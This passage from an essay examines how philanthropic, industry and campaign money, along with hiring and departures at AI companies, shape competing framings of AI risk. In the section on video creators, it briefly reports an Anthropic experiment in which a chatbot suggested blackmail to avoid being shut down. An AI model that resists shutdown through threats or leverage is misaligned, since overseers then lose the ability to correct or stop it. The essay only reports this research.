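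Internal documents are more informative. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*, a 2024 literature review, describes records obtained through lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. The records link companies including ExxonMobil, Shell and Chevron to campaigns that misrepresented the risks of climate change for decades, often through trade associations and front groups. As with tobacco, this evidence counts against the companies but not against every scientist they supported.

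A plan leaked in 1998 suggests that industry could promote doubt about climate science without asking anyone to lie. According to Boykoff and Boykoff, representatives of oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups drew it up in the Washington office of the American Petroleum Institute. They proposed to recruit scientists "who share the industry's views of climate science", train them in public relations and spend $600,000 on media relations. They would judge their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. The draft doesn't prove that anyone carried out the plan, but it clearly describes selection followed by amplification. A scientist recruited this way could have been honest, and so could the reporter who quoted them for balance.

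### When experts are divided

All of these studies rely in some way on the consensus. It allows a coder to mark an article as accurate or inaccurate, and it makes equal treatment a large and obvious distortion. If experts split 60 to 40, equal treatment would make each member of the minority only 1.5 times as visible as each member of the majority, compared with 32 times when they split 97 to three. If the survey behind the 60% could be off by ten points, that ratio could be anywhere from 1 (no distortion) to 2.3, and it would be hard to show that balanced coverage misrepresented expert opinion at all.

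Citation counts would also be less useful for judging experts on AI risk. A climate contrarian with few citations has impressed few researchers in a large field where most agree about the evidence. But when experts work in separate fields that disagree, citation counts may mainly reflect which field is bigger.

This method is difficult to apply to AI because surveys of researchers find wide disagreement about the chance of extinction, and no coder can mark an article as right or wrong about an event that may happen decades from now. An investigator can still test whether one camp gets more coverage than its numbers would predict, as long as they decide beforehand which experts to count and exactly what to ask them. But proportional coverage isn't always the right standard. If five of 100 engineers thought a bridge was about to collapse, few people would want newspapers to give them only 5%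 of the space.

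## Philanthropic and industry money behind rival views of AI risk

Wealthy backers now support every major framing of AI risk. Technology philanthropists have paid for most of the organised work on extinction risk, AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on politicians who favour light regulation, and older foundations support research on present harms. Funding totals are weak evidence for the claim, which each camp tends to make, that money explains its rivals' prominence. Some totals count money spent and others count money promised, and a research grant affects public debate quite differently from a campaign advertisement.

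### Who funded work on extinction

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly gives away the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its founders and early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many effective altruists came to believe that advanced AI might end humanity and that hardly anyone was working on the problem.

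Coefficient has directed about $7 billion since 2014, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, but AI is one of about a dozen causes it supports. A third-party estimate on Longterm Wiki puts its AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at about $336 million, or 12% of its giving in that period. The grants vary widely in size. Open Philanthropy listed $4.1 million for Epoch, which tracks trends in AI, and $100,000 for a Berkeley course on finding flaws in AI systems. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, received $36.6 million in November 2025.

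Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's early engineers, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund asks several recommenders to rate applicants, and its procedure favours a project that one recommender loves over one that all of them mildly like. This can help unusual projects get funded, though someone still has to choose the recommenders. The Future of Life Institute, led by the physicist Max Tegmark, got most of its wealth in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

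For about a decade, most of this money went towards convincing experts and officials. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes hundreds of millions of dollars in grants that funded efforts to urge elite institutions to take the danger seriously, and that created a supply of people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government.

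### How a grant selects

Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research instead of waiting for applications, so it may never consider a researcher its staff haven't noticed. Its open calls also filter people before they apply. *Project Tailwind*, its call for people to start AI safety organisations, begins with "The world is not ready for transformative AI." Someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology is unlikely to apply. A funder has every right to state its premise, but the call selects for people who already agree with it, much as the drug companies did when they backed Joel Morganroth.

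Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge. They examined its web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other. A student might discover the subject on a forum, get advice from a careers charity, win a fellowship, and publish work that earlier fellows review. Some years later, the same person may be judging applications. At each step, people with doubts are a little more likely to drop out, even if nobody rejects them for their opinions.

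Leaders in the field hold strong views. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, 59 attendees gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Selection would produce a high estimate, but so would persuasion, if people who study the danger closely tend to become more worried. Only a before-and-after comparison that included rejected applicants could distinguish the two explanations.

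In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest for work that might change its mind about AI, and several of the winners argued that the danger was smaller than the foundation thought. Such prizes are tiny compared with its grants, but they are some evidence that the foundation doesn't only want agreement.

Policy fellowships also help determine which AI specialists work in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded, has placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies and paid their salaries. The institute chooses the fellows, and each office decides whether to take one. An office with a tight budget may accept a free AI specialist without asking who else it could have had. The funder's identity alone can't establish whether this favours the extinction framing, which depends on whom the institute picks.

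### Journalists and video creators

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement that places fellows in newsrooms. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that it now plans to fund newsrooms and reporting projects directly and has pledged $10 million by the end of 2027. A newspaper that accepts such a grant can keep full control of its articles and still publish more about AI than it otherwise would. Finding out whether the money also favours one framing would require comparing the articles of funded reporters with those of their colleagues.

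In spring 2026, OpenAI bought the daily technology talk show TBPN, reportedly for the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. That is at least ten times Tarbell's pledge. The show's staff report to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's political work, and help with the company's marketing. Tarbell publishes Transformer, so Transformer has a stake in the comparison.

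Safety groups have also started paying people who make online videos. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored on the popular science channel SciShow got 1.8 million. Hank Green, the channel's star, told a newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us." ControlAI paid to reach his audience without requiring him to agree with it, so this was amplification with very little selection.

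The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supports experienced creators for eight weeks and requires them to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Videos about job losses count towards the 60%, as do videos about catastrophe, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about work. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects, and its application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

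Audiences also influence which framings spread, even without pressure from funders. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the fellows that one of his videos had flopped. It described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz found a more lurid detail in the research paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video got 10 million views.

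Opponents of regulation may be using similar methods. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found that more than a dozen conservative influencers had published suspiciously similar posts against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The similarity is decent evidence that someone coordinated the posts, but weaker evidence that anyone paid for them.

It is unclear whether paid videos have changed many minds. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. The reaction to Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation post, described in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), showed that unpaid events can reach more people than paid videos.

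### The $2.879 billion total

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture, has spent years documenting the groups that campaign about AI catastrophe and the people who fund them. Fortune (2025) reported that Weiss-Blatt had found hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By Weiss-Blatt's count, these donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. *Nearly $3 Billion*, a new map that Weiss-Blatt published in October 2026, gives a total of $2.879 billion.

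That total combines grants already paid, transfers between organisations, and projected commitments, so it can count the same dollar more than once.

Adding up gifts, grants and pledges can count the same money more than once. Suppose a donor gives $100 million to a foundation, which passes $60 million to a second fund and announces that it will spend the remaining $40 million next year. The second fund then pays $50 million to research groups. These payments and promises total $250 million, although the donor gave only $100 million and the research groups have received half of that. Buterin's gift could be counted twice in this way, once when it reached the Future of Life Institute and again when the institute made grants from it.

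Projected funding is also uncertain. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Those pledges are not legally binding, their value depends on the share price, and nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), a grantmaker asks what would happen if AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn have also invested heavily in AI, so a crash could shrink existing funds as well as expected ones.

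The funders' own figures are hard to reconcile with a jump from about $1 billion to nearly $3 billion in eleven months. Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, half of it to global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. Even if it spent the other $1 billion entirely on AI, other donors would have had to provide almost $900 million more. Weiss-Blatt's later total therefore probably reflects broader counting as well as new grants. For scale, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts Coefficient's commitments to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion over three years.

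It is also hard to decide which grants support the extinction framing. Macroscopic Ventures gave around $30 million in 2025, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, and its interests include the misuse of AI by fanatics and the welfare of AI systems. Much of Epoch's data is as useful to an investor as to someone who fears extinction. A map of the "ecosystem" can reasonably include such groups, but some of the money may not have paid for warnings about human extinction.

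Other critics have published even larger figures. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the *New York Post*'s coverage of a Bull Moose Project report, according to which Moskovitz and allied donors have already spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. The same report puts gifts to candidates, undisclosed-donor groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth of the first figure. *The Proxy Battle* calls the *Post*'s presentation deceptive. The smaller figure is more relevant to a claim about AI, though it includes political donations that may have been unrelated to AI.

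Weiss-Blatt's narrower finding, that a few donors fund much of the organised work on extinction, doesn't depend on the exact total, and Coefficient's own records support it.

### Campaign money

The industry's largest visible spending has been on elections. Much of it goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but many have an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

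Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. The two disagree less than their advertisements suggest, since both accept some regulation and their sharpest dispute is over whether federal rules should replace state ones.

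A third group, the Innovation Council, announced a $100 million campaign for President Trump's AI agenda, as Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reported. Its nonprofit arm, Innovation Council Action, has the approval of David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser.

The groups announced much larger sums than their super PACs' filings show. The table combines two Axios reports, *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) and *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), with figures from Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, and from Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's tracker of campaign filings.

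| Group | What it announced or reportedly told people | What super PAC filings showed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025 | $50.1 million raised in 2025 |
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Over $140 million raised by April 2026 | $75.8 million raised by July 2026 |
| Public First and affiliates | Nearly $50 million raised by February 2026, with a goal of $75 million | $9.2 million raised and $20.8 million spent by July 2026 |
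| Innovation Council | $100 million planned for the midterms | $0 at its launch in March 2026 |

The missing money may be in the affiliated nonprofits, or donors may have pledged it but not yet paid. Anyone who discounts Weiss-Blatt's total because it includes pledges should discount these announcements too.

By the elections of November 3, 2026, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The Innovation Council alone had planned to spend more than that, so it can't have carried out its whole plan through super PACs in those races. But nonprofits can spend money that doesn't appear in the filings. The $79 million also excludes state politics, where Meta put $45 million into a group that fights state AI bills. Meta committed another $65 million to two more super PACs, one for each party. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over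 $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors had given to super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups by September. That total includes Anthropic's money, so it covers more than one side.

More than a quarter of the $79 million was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who helped write the state's AI safety law and ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent over $8 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future saw its target lose but did not get a winner who shared its view. Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (quoted from the Intercept in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

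After that, both networks became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed the filings for the Intercept and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

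Backing candidates who are going to win anyway can make a network look more powerful than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes this effect in Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake reported a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

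Campaign money also doesn't necessarily spread a framing. A Leading the Future affiliate spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican congressional candidate in Texas. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the advertisement called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China", without explicitly mentioning AI. The money helped select a member of Congress, but the advertisement only hinted at the security framing of AI.

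### Lobbying and research on present harms

Lobbying gets less attention than election spending, and disclosure reports make it hard to isolate spending on AI. OpenAI reported $1.76 million in federal lobbying for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Meta reported over $24 million, but that total includes lobbying on privacy, child safety and many other subjects.

Research on present harms depends more on traditional foundations. Timnit Gebru's institute opened in 2021 with $3.7 million from donors including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. In October 2025 ten foundations, again including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on work, education, democracy and other parts of life. The plan covers much more than research on harms, and the money has only been promised, so it belongs with the commitments in Weiss-Blatt's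 map, not with the grants.

These funders also select, since a foundation that has supported civil rights groups for decades will tend to notice the AI researchers who study discrimination. Companies can also favour one present harm over another. Transformer reported that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for $10 million a year to start an institute on AI safety for children. Some child safety groups left a separate coalition when they learned that OpenAI was funding it.

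Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, thinks the money has polarised the field. Hickok says policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or resist, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. The funding totals can't show whether the debate over AI safety has crowded out attention to civil rights, as Hickok suggests.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

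In November 2025 Sacks, then still at the White House, argued on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI, citing Weiss-Blatt's research. Josh Vlasto, a spokesman for Leading the Future, had made a similar charge against Bores that month, calling him a tool of effective altruism. Bores replied, "It sounds like they're searching for a boogeyman" (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

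One reply to Sacks is that his own side has more money. This was plainly true of election funds in mid-2026. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future's main committee had $31.5 million left at the end of June, while Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million between them. But the two networks had spent similar amounts by then, $24.7 million and $20.8 million. Philanthropists also began funding work on extinction long before Leading the Future existed, and Sacks's opponents may well have more money for grants to independent researchers and advocates.

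The comparison also depends on how Anthropic's money is classified. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Anthropic explained its $20 million gift to Public First's parent nonprofit by saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. Sledge notes that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions on condition that the money not go to elections. The nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter of 2026. The transfer didn't necessarily break the condition, but a gift restricted to other work frees an organisation's remaining money for campaigns. Critics say the regulation Anthropic wants would benefit its own business, and Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in the company.

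AlgorithmWatch, a European group that works on present harms, makes nearly the opposite charge to Sacks. Its *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that talk of extinction helped AI companies avoid binding rules. It says the companies' leaders more likely saw the power of the story and used it than agreed on it in a secret meeting. Sacks thinks the same framing hurts the industry. Both could be right about different years or laws, but neither can infer who planned the framing from who benefited from it.

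Another reply is that the funders paid for work on the danger because they already believed in it. Coefficient's history supports this, since its founders' sympathy with effective altruism put it years ahead of other large foundations on AI. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, joined to work on global public health and was at first sceptical of the focus on AI. Andreessen can make the same defence, since he published his case against AI alarm two years before Leading the Future existed. The defence is a good answer to the charge that funders are deceiving people, but not to the charge that their money favours some views over others. Still, concluding that a belief is false because funders selected for it would be the genetic fallacy.

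A more serious problem with Sacks's claim about public opinion is that Seismic found people rank extinction last among their fears about AI. If extinction campaigners had manufactured the distrust, people should mainly fear extinction. On election night in 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and such campaigns usually concern electricity bills, water and noise. Transformer calls traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. Some paid creators do talk about jobs, so the funders may have added a little to these other worries too, but they seem unlikely to have created most of them.

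### Humans First

Humans First says it is building a nonpartisan movement to give the public more control over AI. Its main campaign asks politicians to refuse money from large AI companies and their investors. Its organisers include Jeremy Ornstein, formerly of the climate group Sunrise Movement, and Amy Kremer, who co-founded Women for Trump. About 75 people attended a Humans First meeting at a Manhattan church in early 2026.

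Half an hour into the meeting, Sacks shared an essay that called Humans First a fake. His post got more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, so many more people heard of the group from its critics than from its events.

The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel, reports that two employees of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, incorporated Humans First without publicising that they worked at the center. The center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient. Schachtel argues that effective altruists needed a group that conservatives would trust, and so recruited Joe Allen, a contributor to Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme. The essay calls Humans First a "censorship vehicle", but it cites no proposal by the group to restrict political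 speech.

Ornstein told NBC News that the center had incubated Humans First and given it a loan, which the group would repay from individual donations. Allen denied that he had been recruited as a front, saying "I have not been head-hunted and stooged" and that he had worked on the subject for many years. The center denied that effective altruism was behind the group, and wrote that the less influence the movement had on AI safety, "the better".

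The two accounts agree that a safety nonprofit helped start Humans First, but disagree about whether its founders hid this and whether its members' views are their own. Schachtel concedes a good deal on the second point. Writing about Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who had signed a related declaration on AI, he says the coalition's architects "didn't build these views. They harvested them." If so, the organisers selected and amplified opinions that conservatives already held.

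"Astroturf" usually means a campaign that pretends to have popular support. Humans First would fit that description if it stayed dependent on the center's money and its members were mostly staff of allied groups, which Schachtel says was true of its early Instagram account. Its later financial accounts could help settle this by showing whether small donors repaid the loan.

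## AI companies: which research is done, who is hired and who leaves

AI companies also influence the debate by employing many of the people who study AI risk and deciding what they work on, what they may publish and who replaces them when they leave. Like a foundation's grants, these decisions can favour one framing even if everyone involved is sincere.

### What company researchers study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American nonprofit Social Science Research Council, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, and used keywords and an OpenAI model to class 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability.

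The companies' safety research focused on testing models and on alignment (getting models to behave as people intend). Much of it examined models before their release. Research on bias came mainly from universities.

The team also searched the generative AI papers for words connected with risks in everyday use, such as "misinformation" and "clinician". Only 4% of company papers contained any of them, but the university figure was just 6%. The differences are larger for some individual subjects. In this table, the last column shows how many papers the companies would have written if they had given each subject the same share of their output as the universities did:

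| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Company papers at the universities' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 12 |

The companies wrote well under half the expected number of papers on medicine and misinformation, and twice the expected number on errors, which drive customers away. They seem to have chosen these topics for commercial reasons, but they also roughly matched the universities on persuasion and auditing, where findings could embarrass them. The counts are small and exclude the companies' private research.

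Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and an "ideology" of existential risk, which they think directs attention to the model and away from the products built around it. Their data can't separate these causes, because alignment research makes a chatbot more useful to customers and people who fear extinction also consider it essential. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the simpler explanation that companies do some research on harms in use, but that it competes badly for resources with projects that make money.

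The study had funders too, including the Omidyar Network and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, and foundations also select.

These choices of topic matter more as companies do more of the field's work. Industry made 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. About 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took industry jobs in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia.

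Some of these trends may have reversed. According to a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the new PhDs went to academia instead of industry. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that the share of papers at ten top AI conferences that acknowledged company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They suggest that companies may now be publishing more through their own channels.

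Company papers also get more attention. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, companies wrote 30% of the generative AI papers but received 60% of the citations.

### The Grey Hoodie Project

Companies also give money to university researchers who might otherwise criticise them. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, tried to measure how common this is. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit scientists.

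Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of these, 49 had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015, and 33 of the 49 gave enough information about their funding. Nineteen of the 33 (58%) had at some time received a grant or award from a large technology company. When the researchers also counted student funding and past jobs, including internships, the number rose to 32.

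The 58% of ethicists with company funding matches the share among all the professors in the paper who worked on AI and disclosed their funding (48 of 83). The companies therefore seem to have funded AI researchers in general, rather than campaigned to win over ethicists. The true figure for ethicists could be anywhere from 39% to 71%, because the funding of 16 of them is unknown.

Abdalla and Abdalla list four purposes that tobacco money served in universities: making the industry look responsible, influencing universities' decisions, steering researchers' questions and finding sympathetic academics. They argue that technology money can serve the same purposes, whether or not anyone intends it to. Finding sympathetic academics is selection in the sense used here. They give the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation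 should fund. Steering researchers' questions instead changes what people study after they take the money.

The paper can't show which of these happened. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, or what the same professor wrote before and after a grant. The paper counts a professor who won a small award twenty years ago the same as one whose laboratory depends on Google. The four universities are also unusually rich and well connected. The paper makes no claim about technology companies' intentions because, as it acknowledges, nobody has forced the companies to release internal documents on the scale of the tobacco lawsuits.

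Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose the tobacco comparison partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because early readers had dismissed the problem. The comparison may have led readers to take the paper more seriously, but it also encourages them to assume that the grants did harm, which needs evidence. Ties to industry also don't determine what people say, since Mohamed Abdalla had himself been an intern at Google, which counts as a tie under the paper's broader measure.

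### How hiring filters views

Three decisions shape who works at a company that builds advanced AI. First, people decide whether to apply, and someone who thinks nobody should build superhuman AI is unlikely to want a job building it. Then the company chooses among the applicants, and a manager who worries about losing control of AI will probably favor candidates who share that worry. Finally, employees decide whether to stay, and those who keep losing arguments about the company's direction tend to leave first.

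Suppose a field has 1,000 qualified researchers. Of these, 200 fear that AI will cause human extinction, and half of that group think careful people should build it anyway, before careless people do. The other 800 are not alarmed. A company that presents itself as the careful one might end up with these numbers:

| | Alarmed, would build | Alarmed, would not build | Not alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
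| In the field | 100 | 100 | 800 |
| Apply | 40 | 5 | 80 |
| Get hired | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Remain after three years | 16 | 0 | 12 |

Only 20% of the field was alarmed, but 57% of the remaining staff are, and all of them believe in building. None of the 1,000 people changed their mind. Outsiders often find it suspicious that people work on a technology they say could kill everyone, and some conclude that the fear is a sales pitch. The example shows how a company could end up with such a workforce even if its employees mean what they say.

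Real employees do change their minds. They make friends at work, hear the same arguments every day and may own shares worth a lot of money. Surveying employees before and after they join would show how much of the consensus came from hiring and how much developed on the job.

### Three departures

Gebru, whose later institute is among the foundation grantees mentioned above, co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI until December 2020. She and colleagues inside and outside the company had written a paper warning that very large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text and produce fluent writing that people mistake for understanding. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says that Google fired her.

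Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper for review a day before their deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Some of Gebru's colleagues replied that Google didn't normally enforce the two-week rule.

OpenAI set up its superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups to integrate it better. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products". Chief executive Sam Altman agreed with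 him that the company had a lot more to do, but Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). In October the company disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for AI that matches human abilities, and moved the members to other teams. These events suggest that safety-focused staff were more likely to leave than other employees, but testing this would require knowing how many of OpenAI's other employees left over the same period. People also leave AI companies for reasons unrelated to safety. When several prominent researchers left the start-up Thinking Machines in January 2026, a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise".

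Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. WIRED's sources said that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that at least one other team member had left.

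Soon afterwards, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. In Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, OpenAI said it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover how people use AI and what it does for society.

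The three cases involve different framings. Gebru's paper was about present harms, Leike feared losing control of future systems, and the economists were studying jobs and growth. A simple explanation for all three is that researchers get into trouble when their work slows down a product or makes it look bad, whatever danger they have in mind. Some of Gebru's supporters suspect that companies filter out only critics of present harms, but that would not explain Leike's case.

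Departures also move views between companies and out of the industry. Leike, an alarmed researcher, left OpenAI and joined its rival Anthropic within weeks. Many such moves would make the companies differ more from one another even if the industry as a whole stayed the same. Gebru's departure from the industry made her views rarer inside Google, but she became much better known and her views became more prominent outside the company.

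### Where selection ends and suppression begins

Selection changes who works at a company, while suppression stops people who already work there from saying what they think. For example, a company that hires only optimistic economists is selecting, and one that hires a pessimist and then blocks their paper is suppressing. The result may look the same to the public, but only suppression leaves employees who would speak differently if they no longer faced a penalty.

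OpenAI's former exit terms were suppression by this standard. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After the terms became public, Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

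The threat could deter people from speaking even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they couldn't know that it wouldn't. It also means that a count of public complaints by former OpenAI staff before May 2024 would probably have been too low, and might have suggested that people were leaving happily. In a June 2024 letter, covered in The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*, a group of former employees said that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns.

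Publication review is harder to classify. Companies have legitimate reasons to check a paper before release, such as protecting trade secrets, customers' privacy or their reputation for careful work. The check becomes suppression when reviewers block a paper for its conclusions and would have passed an equally flawed paper that flattered the company. Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult the policy and public relations teams about certain topics, according to leaked documents from 2020 that Abdalla and Abdalla cite. That makes Dean's explanation harder to accept, although it doesn't prove that anyone rejected Gebru's paper for its tone. The paper came out in March 2021 anyway.

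Researchers often keep quiet even though no manager has blocked their work and their views haven't changed. For example, an economist who has watched two colleagues leave may drop a study of job losses without being asked. An outside observer would have trouble detecting this because there is no rejected paper or resignation to find.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

AI companies do not completely filter or silence their staff. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which warns that AI research may soon become automated and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such development.

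A copy of the list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir on launch day, July 28 (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who wrote the resignation post mentioned above, also signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a rough estimate, made that evening from LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic staff, 3.3% of OpenAI staff and 1.9% of Google staff had signed.

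Those shares fit the idea that the company most associated with safety attracts the most alarmed people. They also fit the idea that signing was easiest at Anthropic, where the chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement and the company endorsed it.

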